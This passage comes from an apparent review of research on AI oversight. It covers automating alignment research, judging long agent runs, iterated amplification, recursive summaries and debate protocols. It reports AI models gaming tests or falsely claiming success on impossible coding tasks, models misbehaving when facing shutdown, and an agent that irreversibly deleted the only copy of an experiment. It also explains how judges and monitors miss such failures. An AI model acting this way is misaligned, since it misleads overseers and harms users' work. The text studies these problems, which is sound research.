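Falahati and colleagues also prove an impossibility theorem. When the owner's and the public's favourites differ, no process of this kind can have all three of these properties: (1) outputs that are favourites of only the owner and outputs that are favourites of only the public each keep a share of the total, (2) swapping the owner's and the public's rewards leaves the final result unchanged, and (3) the final result doesn't depend on the first model's outputs.

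Their experiments are small. In one, GPT-2, a 2019 language model, learned within 10 generations to write four-word sentences, the length both sides preferred. In another, the two sides had no preferred length in common, and sentences settled at about four words. This second result is weak evidence that the owner prevails, because the paper gives the owner's preferred length as one to three words in one place and three to four in another.

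The theorems assume a highly idealised setting in which each model reproduces the selected outputs exactly, preferences never change or form cycles, and the original human data shrink to a negligible share. Falahati and colleagues cite earlier work by Gerstgrasser and others in which keeping the old data prevented a similar collapse.

The owner's advantage also depends on the assumption that each new model copies the owner's selection. Suppose the owner gives one output a reward of 1 and another a reward of 0, while the public gives the first 0 and the second 2. Under the theorem, the owner's favourite survives. But if the next model trained only on outputs that had passed both selections, each made from large pools, the two rewards would add up and the public's favourite would take over.

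Within these limits, the model explains why small errors grow. A judge's bias enters the selection formula in the same way as a real preference, so a developer who wants the best outputs gets those with the highest sum of quality and bias. Repeated selection removes even outputs that are only slightly behind on that sum.

### Can AI agents do alignment research?

Some developers plan to have AI agents take over much of alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Each generation of agents would help to establish that the next, more capable one is safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that this could fail badly even if no agent tries to sabotage the work. The authors are at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

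1. Before releasing a new agent, the developer needs an accurate estimate of the probability that it is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues a hidden objective.
2. That estimate requires judgments that have no clear criteria and that people systematically get wrong.
3. Research by AI agents will therefore contain errors that reviewers miss, and these will be harder to find than the errors in human research.
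4. Developers can't rely on trial and error to correct them, because one overconfident estimate could lead to the release of a dangerous agent.
5. The agents must therefore make these judgments reliably the first time, and there is no proven way to train them to do so.

Training on reviewers' approval removes the errors they catch and leaves the rest. Suppose an agent's reports contain 90 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90 percent of the obvious errors and 10 percent of the subtle ones. If each round of training reduces each kind of error by the share that reviewers catch, about 1 obvious error and 8 subtle ones remain after two rounds. The reports contain far fewer errors, but reviewers now catch only 18 percent of them, down from 82 percent. A developer who still relied on the old figure would greatly underestimate how many errors get past review. Errors that make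 work look better, such as overstated results, can become more common because reviewers reward them.

There is good evidence that current training produces such behaviour. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests from 2026 on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29 percent of the time. But the testers caught these cases, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. They give plausible reasons why errors by AIs doing research should be harder to find than human errors, such as unfamiliar kinds of mistakes and the volume of work, but they give no measurements comparing the two.

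An assessment can be wrong even if every paper behind it is right about its own results. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all rely on the same theory of how agents behave, each with evidence that the next agent isn't scheming. Suppose the developer starts with a 20 percent probability of scheming, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the agent is not scheming. If the developer treats the papers as independent, the probability falls to 0.02 percent. But if there is a 10 percent chance that the shared theory is false and the papers therefore provide no evidence, the probability is still about 2 percent, or about 80 times higher. Ten more papers based on the same theory would hardly change it.

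The developer could ask an agent to pick a few key papers, which would make the overlaps easier to see. But as Bowkis and colleagues point out, the developer would then have to trust the agent's choice.

Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, draws on alignment work at Anthropic and is optimistic about how much alignment research people can judge. He argues that researchers can already measure progress in several areas, for instance by having one model try to provoke misconduct in another, and that the immediate goal is only an agent as good as human alignment researchers, who could read and understand its work. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?*, expects people to judge experimental alignment research about as well as they judge other science, which has a good record, though some other forms of alignment research may be harder to evaluate.

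These replies weaken the claim that errors will go unnoticed in most of the work. They do less to resolve doubts about the final estimate, which depends on what a good test score implies about behaviour in untested situations. Leike acknowledges that Anthropic made little progress on hard tasks without clear criteria, despite working on them for much of 2025.

Leike also suggests having models replicate the most interesting results many times. This helps with random errors, but copies of one model are likely to repeat the same misjudgment. In a comment on Leike's post, Jacob Pfau, one of Bowkis's co-authors, argues that science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, and that research by one model or a few related ones would lose this protection. People could restore some of it by continuing to check the important results, but only for errors they can recognise.

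Bowkis and colleagues concede that science has often recovered from bad judgment. Physicists in the 19th century, for example, widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. It is unclear whether alignment research allows such corrections before a mistake does serious harm.

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* contrasts testing an AI's alignment with training an AI to make money. A developer can begin with a simulated trading account, then risk a little real money, then more, and learn something at each stage. The most direct test of alignment would be to give a possibly dangerous agent the chance to do serious harm, and safer tests may not predict what it would do with that chance.

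Less dangerous failures still provide some feedback. Leike reports that Anthropic's models used to misbehave in tests where, for example, they faced being shut down, and that fairly simple additions to their training reduced this almost to zero. So trial and error has worked for models whose actions people can understand. This is less reassuring about an agent whose actions people can't understand, or one that behaves well only because it recognises a test.

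Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments on the weakest premises. In one, a team would have a model hide errors in a collection of research papers, and other people would try to find them with help from AI agents. In another, agents would forecast sets of related events with known outcomes, to test whether they can combine overlapping evidence. Bowkis and colleagues don't conclude that people should do all the research themselves, which has its own risk. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* argues that if AI labour greatly speeds up capabilities work, safety work has to keep pace or slow that work down.

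## Checking long agent runs by the step or as a whole

Mathematical solutions suit step-by-step judging because each line depends on the lines above it. An agent that edits files and runs commands also changes things outside its text, and the effects may appear much later. Its overseer can judge the steps, the finished run, or a summary of it, but can miss a failure with any of these methods.

### The assumption behind step-by-step checking

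Step-by-step checking assumes that an overseer can judge whether a step is correct using only the task and the earlier steps. This is true in algebra. If a solution goes from 3x + 5 = 20 to 3x = 15 and then to x = 5, the overseer can check each line against the previous one, and no later line can make a valid line invalid. The last line is the answer, so checking every line also checks the answer.

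The billing task doesn't meet the condition, because an early detail may matter only later. Suppose step 9 stores exchange rates to two decimal places, which changes dollar prices by less than half a percent. At step 60, the agent finds a list of more currencies and adds the yen. One yen is worth about 0.006 euros, which rounds to 0.01, so an item priced at 1,000 yen costs 10 euros instead of 6. The rounding was reasonable given the first eight steps, and anyone who has forgotten it by step 60 will see nothing wrong with adding the yen.

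The agent may also drop a requirement. Suppose refunds must use the exchange rate of the original sale. The agent includes this in its plan at step 15 but never writes the code. No step contradicts the requirement, so the overseer has nothing to mark wrong until the agent reports that it is done. Or the agent may fix one failing test after another, where each fix is sensible on its own, and run out of time before it adds support for paying in a second currency.

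Such failures are common. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, examined 2,518 agent runs on software repair, terminal tasks and bioinformatics, some as long as 200 steps. Annotators looked for the first wrong step in each run. They counted a decision as wrong if it was a mistake on the evidence the agent had at the time and led away from a solution. The published figures imply roughly these totals:

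| | No wrong step | At least one wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Agent solved the task | 810 runs | 340 runs |
| Agent failed the task | 590 runs | 780 runs |

Suppose an overseer reproduces these labels perfectly and accepts a run only if every step passes. The overseer's verdict matches the outcome in 63 percent of runs, compared with 54 percent for rejecting every run. Of the runs the overseer accepts, 42 percent failed. Annotators may have missed mistakes in some of these, since they agreed well but not perfectly on which runs contained a mistake. The rule also rejects 340 runs in which the agent solved the task despite a mistake. In software repair, the agent made a mistake in 44 percent of all solved runs, and it often recovered because a failing test revealed the error.

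### Judging the finished run

An overseer who judges only the finished run doesn't need the assumption, but has to find the decisive evidence in a long record. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models as judges of agents that operate computers and phones. The benchmark has 1,019 runs of up to 100 steps. Three people labelled each run, and senior reviewers settled disagreements. The judge reads the full text of the agent's thoughts and actions, sees the last five screenshots, and decides whether the agent completed the task.

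The best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was right on 89.7 percent of runs. On 284 hard cases, mostly runs the annotators had disagreed on, it was right on 69.7 percent, the same score a judge would get by rejecting every run. Across all judges, wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections three to one.

Accuracy also fell with length. Sun and colleagues had eight judges assess runs from OSWorld, an older benchmark of desktop tasks, and compared the verdicts with those of OSWorld's own checking scripts. Accuracy was 0.76 on runs of up to 16 steps and 0.57 on longer ones, while the false positive rate, which measures wrong acceptances, rose from 0.20 to 0.37. These rates appear to be shares of all verdicts. If so, wrong rejections rose only from 4 to 6 percent of verdicts, and wrong acceptances made up 20 of the 24 percentage points of error on shorter runs and 37 of the 43 on longer ones. This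 is roughly in line with the 88 percent share of errors that the researchers report overall.

The researchers explain this by saying that five screenshots can't confirm that a long task is complete. Their other results give this explanation little support. When they varied the number of screenshots from 1 to 16 on their own benchmark, accuracy changed by two or three points with no trend, although more screenshots might still help on the longest runs. Removing the text of the agent's thoughts and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points and changed 23 percent of verdicts. Judges thus rely heavily on the agent's own account, so they can easily accept a failed run that ends with a confident claim of success.

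Part of the drop may occur because long runs fail more often, which gives a lenient judge more chances to accept a failed run. Failed runs in OSReward were markedly longer than successful ones. For example, a judge might accept 60 percent of failed runs, whatever their length. If a third of short runs and 62 percent of long runs fail, that judge wrongly accepts 20 percent of all short runs and 37 percent of all long runs. The OSWorld figures can't separate this effect from worse judging. The checking scripts also make mistakes, so some of the judge's apparent errors may be script errors.

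Showing the judge more of the run can make its verdict worse. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge on 123 runs in which a single screenshot is enough to tell whether the agent succeeded. Adding other screenshots from the same run to that one lowered the judge's F1 score, which combines the share of its acceptances that are right with the share of successful runs it accepts, from 68 to 61. Adding meaningless images of the same size did not lower the score, so the competing content caused the drop, not the longer input. With more screenshots, the judge accepted more failed runs, and the share of its acceptances that were right fell from 56 to 45 percent. The judge was a small model with 8 billion parameters, and a larger one may be less affected.

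### Locating the first mistake

A verdict on the whole run doesn't show a developer what to fix. Rahman and colleagues therefore built TRAVERSE, a benchmark of 1,423 runs in which a judge has to name the first wrong step or report that there is none. They tested six large models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives the best result in each column. The F1 scores measure only whether the judge flagged the runs that contain a mistake, and the last column shows what a judge would score by flagging every run.

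| Domain | Average steps in flawed runs | First mistake located exactly | F1 for flagging flawed runs | F1 from flagging every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair | 28 | 27% | 70 | 68 |
| Terminal tasks | 35 | 32% | 88 | 86 |
| Bioinformatics | 12 | 63% | 80 | 54 |

Rahman and colleagues conclude that detecting a failure is much easier than locating it. But in the two domains with long runs, the best judge detected flawed runs hardly better than a judge that flags everything. Individual judges erred in opposite directions. On software repair, GPT-5.5 caught 82 percent of flawed runs, but 39 percent of the runs it flagged were sound, while Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 32 percent of flawed runs.

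The judges often came close to the right step. GPT-5.5 identified the exact step of the first mistake in 22 percent of flawed software runs and came within three steps of it in 49 percent. That may be enough for a person debugging the run, but not for a training method that penalises one particular step.

It is less clear how much of the difficulty comes from length. Bioinformatics runs are shorter, but they also involve different work, and a random guess is more likely to be right among 12 steps than among 28. The paper reports that judges were off by the most steps on the longest runs within each domain, but it has only a placeholder for the supporting figure. None of the six judges is from the newest generation of models.

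The researchers then trained Scout, a verifier with 4 billion parameters, to mark every step of a run. The training data came from 2,416 software and terminal runs with about 75,000 labelled steps, 9 percent of them wrong. Another model, given the correct labels, wrote out reasoning that led to them, and Scout first learned to imitate this reasoning. It then trained by reinforcement learning on its own attempts. For a run that contains mistakes, its reward was

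0.7 × (share of correct steps passed × share of wrong steps caught) + 0.3 if it flags the run

Multiplying the two shares gives zero to a verifier that passes every step and so catches nothing, whereas averaging them would give it 0.5. Suppose a run has 36 correct steps and 4 wrong ones, and Scout passes 33 of the correct steps and catches 2 of the wrong ones. The product is 0.46 and the reward is 0.62. If the reward required every mark to be right, this attempt would earn nothing, and the verifier would rarely get any signal on a long run. On a run without mistakes, however, Scout earns the full reward if it passes every step and nothing if it flags any.

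Rahman and colleagues report that Scout located first mistakes better than the much larger models did. They also used Scout to choose among several attempts at the same task, which raised the success rate from 81.8 to 90.2 percent on Terminal-Bench, from 75.6 to 78.0 percent on SWE-bench Verified, and from 50.1 to 53.2 percent on the bioinformatics tasks, which Scout had never seen in training. The gain on Terminal-Bench is seven or eight of 89 tasks. On SWE-bench, one of the agents in the comparison already solved 76.8 percent in a single attempt, so the gain over that agent is only six of 500 tasks.

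For this selection, Scout ranked the attempts by the probability it gave to the whole run being correct, without using its marks for individual steps. The gains therefore suggest that training on step labels can produce a good judge of whole runs, but they don't show that locating the mistake helped.

### Rubrics, averages and summaries

Two training methods from 2026 combine a verdict on the run with information about how the agent worked. Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, score a finished software run against a rubric that a model writes for each issue. The rubric lists the files and functions the agent should change, the kind of edit it should make, and a reasonable number of steps. The abstract promises feedback on intermediate steps, but in training the method gives one score, s, to the completed run. The score lies between 0 and 1 and enters the reward as follows:

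- **Tests fail:** (1 - γ) × s
- **Tests pass:** γ + (1 - γ) × s

The constant γ is between 0.5 and 1. If it is 0.7, failed runs score at most 0.3 and passing runs at least 0.7. A mistaken rubric therefore can't put a failed run above a passing one. It can still distort the ranking within each group, for example by lowering the score of a sound fix in a file the rubric doesn't list.

Compared with training on test results alone, the rubric raised the share of issues solved from 36.2 to 38.9 percent for a small model and from 61.1 to 63.5 percent for a larger one. Each gain is about a dozen of the 500 issues. Both models also used about 10 percent fewer tokens.

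Han and colleagues later use the same scorer on unfinished runs, to choose the agent's next action from several candidates. The larger model solved 71.2 percent of issues this way, compared with 69.9 percent when it completed several attempts and picked one, and it took a third as many actions in the software environment. This is better than one would expect from Nikulkov's tests, in which ordinary reward models did poorly on half-finished responses.

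SeekJudge scores single steps but uses the whole run to judge each one. It first turns every step into a few lines of text, and a model reads the resulting timeline, reopening single screenshots for more detail. The model then scores the run and puts each step into one of nine classes, worth between -0.15 and +0.15. Some classes depend on what happens later. For example, the model classes an action as wrong only if a later step uses its result or the action makes the final result wrong. If the agent drops a requirement, the model can locate the error in the agent's final report by marking the report as a false claim.

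The reward is the score for the whole run plus twice the average step score. Wan and colleagues average the step scores so that a run earns nothing extra for being longer. If an agent reaches four milestones worth 0.15 each and its other steps score zero, the step term adds 0.06 in a 20-step run and 0.03 in a 40-step run. But averaging also makes a mistake count for less in a longer run, so an agent whose step scores add up to less than zero can improve its average by adding harmless steps. The experiments hardly test this, because training runs stopped after 15 steps.

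In an experiment with presentation software, adding the step term raised success on new tasks from 33.6 to 38.8 percent. Repeated runs typically differed by about 2 points, so the 5.2-point gain has a standard error of nearly 3 points and could be partly chance. A pass-or-fail verdict from SeekJudge gave 35.9 percent, better than the continuous score without the step term.

Wan and colleagues also tried rewarding each step for its own score, in addition to the shared reward. Across six combinations of model and application, the effect ranged from a 10-point loss to a 10-point gain. The average fell by 3.4 points for one model and barely changed for the other. Errors in the step scores may be one reason. On the researchers' own benchmark of difficult cases, the trained judge caught only 33 percent of the wrong steps, and fewer than half of the steps it flagged were wrong. An average over the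 run is less sensitive to such errors than a reward for each step.

A third approach is to shorten the record before judging it. *OPV* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) does this for long mathematical reasoning. One model reduces the reasoning to the steps that lead to the answer, leaving out failed attempts and repeated calculations. A verifier then looks for the first error in this summary. In each round of training, experts labelled mainly the summaries on which the verifier's repeated verdicts disagreed most. They produced over 40,000 labels in all.

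On 2,200 held-out summaries, without access to the correct answers, the verifier correctly identified the first wrong step, or the absence of one, 71.9 percent of the time. The model it was trained from reached 61.7 percent, and the much larger Qwen3-Max-Preview reached 61.0 percent. When Wu and colleagues applied the verifier to a public dataset of solutions whose final answers had all passed a check, it found flawed reasoning in about 7 percent of them.

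The benchmark starts from finished summaries, so these results don't include errors made in summarising. If the summariser corrects a faulty step without reporting it, the verifier will pass a solution that was wrong. Leaving out failed attempts is also riskier in agent work than in mathematics, where an abandoned line of algebra has no effect on the final proof. A failed attempt at the billing task may have overwritten customer records.

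SeekJudge reduces this risk by describing every step and keeping the original screenshots available. In a test with larger models, letting the judge reopen screenshots raised its F1 score from 38.7 to 45.7 for finding wrong steps and from 72.6 to 74.9 for whole runs.

### Combining the judgments

In the billing task, an overseer who checks steps separately could overlook both the missing refund code and the yen rounding error. A rubric that includes the refund rule would reveal the missing code, but it would reveal the rounding error only if its author had thought of currencies with small units. A test purchase in yen would reveal the rounding error but not that it began at step 9. A summary might leave out step 9 as a minor detail.

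The experiments favour judging a run primarily by its overall result and using information about the steps to refine that judgment. SWE-TRACE's reward formula guarantees that the overall result takes priority. In SeekJudge, the step term can change the reward by at most 0.3 in either direction, and giving steps more influence brought no consistent benefit. Neither experiment tested runs of several hundred steps, where a verdict on the whole run is least reliable.

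Checking both the final tests and the individual steps can still miss serious harm. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment, yet the run counted as solved. An audit of all the runs found 65 unsafe actions, of which three-quarters were irreversible and 54 percent were in steps that the annotators had labelled correct. Between 3 and 14 of the solved runs contained an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which of two AI judges did the audit.

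An overseer therefore has to check separately whether the agent did anything the task didn't require. Current judges are poor at this too. In OSReward, people marked 59 of 439 successful runs as containing minor actions outside the task. GPT-5.5 scored 58.7 at telling those runs from the rest, on a scale where giving every run the same rating scores 50 and perfect ratings score 100.

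## Errors in iterated amplification and chains of overseers

An overseer who can't judge a long piece of work alone can delegate parts of the judging to AI models. In iterated amplification, copies of one model answer subquestions, and the model then trains on the combined answers. In nested oversight, an overseer approves a slightly stronger model, which then oversees the next one. Both methods could extend oversight to work that no person can check directly, but they base new judgments on earlier ones, so a single mistake can affect everything that depends on it.

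### One round of iterated amplification

In the version of iterated amplification that Christiano and colleagues tested in 2018, the overseer asks a fixed number of subquestions and then gives a combined answer, and the model is then trained to give that answer directly. A second model learns to imitate the overseer's subquestions and combined answers and takes over most of the overseer's work, so a person has to supply far fewer examples.

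At first the copies answer at random, so the overseer correctly answers only the questions that need no help. Once the model has learned those answers, the overseer can use it for slightly harder questions, and the process repeats. With ten subquestions per question, an answer after three rounds depends on up to 1,000 simple answers. Nobody writes out all 1,000, because the model has learned to answer without working through the lower levels.

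Suppose simple answers are wrong 1 percent of the time, errors are independent, and one wrong subanswer always spoils the combined answer. An answer that combines ten subanswers is then wrong 9.6 percent of the time. If the model learns to reproduce these answers, errors included, the error rate is 63 percent after the second round and over 99.9 percent after the third. With k subquestions per question, d rounds and an initial error rate e, it is

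1 - (1 - e)^(k^d)

This is the same rule as for chains in which every step must be right, but here the horizon, k^d, grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Keeping the error rate below 10 percent after three rounds would require an initial error rate of about 1 in 10,000.

The overseer may notice some of the wrong subanswers and ask again. Suppose combining ten subanswers also introduces new errors 1 percent of the time. If the overseer catches 95 percent of wrong subanswers, the error rate levels off at about 2 percent, however many rounds follow. If the overseer catches 90 percent, the rate rises by about one percentage point per round. At 80 percent, it more than doubles each round at first. The error rate therefore stays low only if, on average, the overseer misses fewer than one in ten wrong subanswers.

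### Voting between rounds

In 2016 Paul Christiano proposed reducing the error rate after each round with a step called reliability amplification. Three copies of the model discuss a question, and each proposes an answer. Each then votes for all the proposals it approves of, and the proposal with the most votes wins, with ties broken at random.

Suppose each copy goes wrong independently with probability e = 1 percent. At least two of the three go wrong with probability about 3e², or 0.03 percent. Exactly one goes wrong about 2.9 percent of the time. If the group then chose a proposal at random, the overall error rate would still be 1 percent, the same as for a single copy. If the other two copies always recognise the bad proposal, the error rate falls to 0.03 percent. If they let it through one time in ten, the rate is about 0.3 percent.

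In the best case, reliability amplification more than makes up for the errors that amplification adds. Voting reduces a 1 percent error rate to 0.03 percent, and combining ten answers raises it to 0.3 percent. Voting and combining again brings it down to 0.03 percent. But this works only if the error rate starts below about 3.5 percent. If it starts at 5 percent, it rises to 7 percent after the first vote and combination, and keeps rising.

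Voting also takes three times as many calls, and each copy must spend some effort on discussion. The method depends on conditions that ordinary computing meets more easily. When three computers add the same numbers and one fails, the other two will agree on the one right answer. A question about the billing program may have many good answers. In Christiano's example, each copy picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one. If the copies can't recognise each other's good answers, no vote can bring the error rate below 1 percent.

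Long plans make agreement harder. If the group adopts one copy's first step, that copy may be the only one that knows how the plan continues, and the group would then depend on it. The copies therefore need to agree on both the step and the reasoning behind it. They also need roughly equal abilities, because one faulty copy that is much more capable than the others could sway the group.

The most doubtful condition is that the copies fail independently. A model with an error rate of 1 percent might instead fail every time on one question in 100. All three copies then fail together on that question, and voting leaves the error rate at 1 percent. Voting also makes errors more likely on questions that each copy usually gets wrong.

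### Experiments on simple tasks

In 2018, Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification, without voting, on five tasks with known answers. In one, the model saw a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links and had to find the distance between two points. In another, it had to apply a rearrangement of 64 items up to 64 times and say where a given item ended up. One way to split that question is to ask where the item is after 32 rearrangements, and then where 32 more take it. Six such halvings reduce 64 rearrangements to one.

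The model trained with amplification learned all five tasks almost as fast as one trained directly on correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split questions and combine answers, compared with tens of millions of correct answers for direct training. Amplification used about twice as much computation per question.

The error rate did not grow out of control, even though the model began by answering at random. One reason is that the rounds overlapped. The model kept training on new answers, so as it improved on simple questions, the answers to harder ones improved too, and early mistakes did not stay in the training data permanently.

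But the experiments replaced the human overseer with a computer program that always asked useful subquestions and combined the answers correctly. As Christiano and colleagues point out, the results don't show whether people can break down real tasks.

Richard Möhn later added overseer failures to the same system. In *Training a tiny SupAmp model on easy tasks*, the trained model became more reliable than the combination of overseer and model copies that produced its training answers. This can happen because random errors are hard to learn. If 90 percent of the training answers to one kind of question are right and the wrong ones follow no pattern, the best single prediction is still the right answer, so training works much like a majority vote over many similar questions.

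This undermines the assumption that the model reproduces every error it trains on, but only for random errors. If the overseer always misreads the refund rule in the same way, the misreading is a pattern the model can learn. Möhn used a very small model on easy tasks, and says that the experiments yielded few insights and that mistakes made some of the other results useless.

### Recursive book summaries

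*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) is the fullest test with people. In this project, OpenAI researchers trained GPT-3 models to summarise whole books, mostly novels, averaging over 100,000 words. They divided each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised every passage, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 summaries, and continued until one summary covered the book. This usually took four levels of summaries, counting the passage summaries as the first.

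Labellers wrote example summaries and compared pairs of summaries from the model, and the model was trained on both. Reading a book took over 12 hours and writing a summary another hour, more than 50 times as long as a single small task. The labellers therefore judged each summary only against the text directly below it, which was a passage of the book at the bottom level and a set of the model's summaries at higher levels.

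For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated summaries of the whole book from 1 to 7. The best model received a 6 for over 5 percent of its summaries and a 5 for over 15 percent. On average, its summaries were much worse than human ones. Ratings for whole books were also well below those for every kind of smaller task.

Wu and colleagues explain that the whole-book rating reflects errors from every level. For example, if each level keeps 90 percent of what matters in the text below it, four levels keep 66 percent. The whole-book raters had read the book, so they could notice errors that the labellers at higher levels could not see.

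One error came from a passage of *Pride and Prejudice* in which someone asks for the main character's hand. The chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance, but the model's input was only the passage, and it wrote that the request was for "her hand in marriage". A labeller at the next level had to treat this as true. To that labeller, a summary that repeated the false proposal would have looked accurate, and one that left it out might have looked incomplete. Labellers at higher levels can therefore preserve an error from below even when they correctly judge the text they are given.

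Some information disappears even when no individual summary contains a mistake. If two characters slowly come to resent each other, each sign of it may be too minor to include in a chapter summary, even though the resentment is a major theme of the book.

Wu and colleagues suggest letting labellers consult the original text whenever the lower-level summaries seem confusing or contradictory. The labeller would then judge how well a summary covers that part of the book, using the lower-level summaries only as an aid. Wu and colleagues didn't try this, partly because their models could read only 2,048 tokens at a time. Current models can read whole books, which largely removes that obstacle. But a labeller would still miss an error like the marriage proposal if it seemed plausible enough not to check.

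### Why training on the whole tree didn't help

Wu and colleagues first trained the model only to summarize passages from the start of each book and to combine those summaries into one. This model did about as well on whole books as models trained on all levels of summary. Their last large model trained on all levels was noticeably worse than the one before it.

They offer several possible reasons. Summaries became less coherent at higher levels, and labellers agreed with each other less when their source text was less coherent, which made the training data for those levels noisier. The model also trained on summaries from earlier models but later had to work from its own, which differed from those it had trained on. Only about a third of the reinforcement learning used bottom-level passages, although these make up most of the tree.

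None of these reasons fully explains why the last model got worse. Its ratings fell at every level, so it did not simply trade quality at the bottom for quality at the top. Wu and colleagues could not rule out chance or a bug in the training code. They found that more training on bottom-level passages generally improved the summaries one level up, which suggests that reducing errors early was more useful than training the model to handle them later.

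The tree also makes some errors easier to find. If the final summary contains a surprising fact, a person can trace it through the lower summaries to the original passage. This takes a few checks, compared with 12 hours to read the book. Tracing doesn't help with facts that are missing from the summary.

### Newer tests of recursion

More recent systems let a model decide how to divide a task. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), a model splits a long input and calls copies of itself on the parts. Models often recovered from a poor first split, but the first split still affected the final result. Letting the copies call further copies lowered the average performance of one model, Qwen3-Coder, because it and its copies often wrote faulty code.

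*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) points out that a single long chain of reasoning has the same problem, since one early error can affect everything after it. Recursion offers some protection because each copy returns only its answer and discards its working. A mistake in the working can't affect other parts of the task unless it changes the answer. But discarding the working also leaves the overseer with less evidence for judging whether the answer is right.

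These systems solve tasks, and judging may work differently. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) tests whether judging a critique of an answer is easier than judging the answer itself, and whether judging a critique of that critique is easier still. This held when people judged critiques written by people or by AI. When AI models both wrote and judged the critiques, they tended to add up the lower-level judgments rather than look for the decisive error. An extra level that only counts earlier verdicts can't correct an error that most of them share.

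Even correct subanswers can be hard to combine if they are uncertain. Suppose the billing change is safe only if ten subclaims are all true, and the overseer correctly gives each a 95 percent probability. If the subclaims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is about 60 percent. It could be 95 percent if they all depend on one shared assumption, and it is 50 percent if no two can be false together. The overseer can't tell from the ten probabilities alone which case applies. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods of recursive oversight have no satisfactory way to handle such dependencies. They add that several subclaims can depend on each other as a group even when no two are correlated.

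Bowkis and colleagues also note that some subquestions will still require difficult judgments on which experts disagree. Splitting the task helps as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole. In October 2026, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) still listed it as an open question which tasks people can usefully divide this way.

### Obfuscated arguments

Debate is another way to judge work through its parts. Two AI models defend opposing answers, and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. In the recursive form, one debater splits its answer into subclaims, the other picks one to dispute, and they repeat this until the disputed claim is simple enough to judge. With ten subclaims per round and three rounds, the judge checks only one of 1,000 simple claims. The method works if the opposing debater can find a false claim.

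*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. A debater with the wrong answer could often build an argument so large and detailed that neither debater knew where its serious flaw was, so the opposing debater couldn't point it out. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

As a simplified example, suppose a debater claims that RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, is prime. The debater divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. A quick test proves that the number isn't prime, so the other debater knows that at least one of these subclaims is false. But finding out which would mean factoring the number, and nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time. If only one or two of the 1,000 subclaims are false, a judge who checks one at random will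 almost always find it true.

The judge could reject this argument because the proof behind the quick test is short enough to check. The physics arguments were harder to dismiss because honest arguments were also long and depended on many claims. Barnes and Christiano began writing out two honest arguments, and each had around 30 claims when it was less than half complete. On the simplest claims, the debaters' probabilities differed by at most about 4 percentage points (100 percent versus 96 percent).

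If a conclusion depends on 30 independent claims that each have a 99 percent chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 74 percent. At 96 percent each, that chance is 29 percent. A judge who can't tell 99 percent from 96 percent therefore can't tell whether to believe the conclusion.

Iterated amplification has the same weakness. Barnes explains in a comment that an overseer may split a question into subquestions that the model can't answer. Someone may be unable to tell the resulting tree of questions from a good one without checking all of it.

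Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for flaws or robust enough to hold despite a few flaws. Their evidence comes from human debaters on one kind of question, and Barnes says the researchers didn't systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proposes a debate in which nobody has to find the flaw in an answer. One model, the prover, splits its answer into subclaims. The other, the estimator, assigns a probability to each combination of true and false subclaims. The prover then picks a subclaim and labels the estimator's probability for it as too high, too low or about right. They repeat the process on that subclaim, and in the last round a person's judgment replaces the estimate.

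The prover gains points by correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors and loses points by predicting it wrongly. In every round but the last, the scoring compares the estimator's probability for a claim with the probability implied by its new estimates for the parts of that claim. The more the two differ, the more points the prover gains or loses.

Suppose an obfuscated argument has ten subclaims, exactly one is false, and neither model can identify it. The estimator can assign each subclaim a 90 percent chance of being true while assigning the conclusion, which needs all ten, a zero percent chance. If the prover picks a subclaim and challenges its estimate as too low, it gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 points the other time. On average it gains nothing, so it can't benefit from hiding the flaw.

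The difficulty is that a dishonest estimator can give the same probabilities when all ten subclaims are true. It is then completely wrong about the conclusion but only 10 percentage points off on each subclaim, so an honest prover gains little by pointing this out. The method therefore works only for arguments that small errors can't overturn. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if the following holds for every ε:

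If each subanswer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε.

This must hold however the errors are correlated. If a conclusion needs all ten subclaims, ρ is 10, because ten separate 5 percent risks can add up to 50 percent. But suppose the conclusion is that most studies of a drug show a benefit, and 80 of 120 studies do. At least 20 of those 80 would have to be wrong to remove the majority. If each study has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, four of the 80 are wrong on average, so 20 or more can be wrong at most a fifth of the time. Here ρ is 4, although the argument rests on 120 studies.

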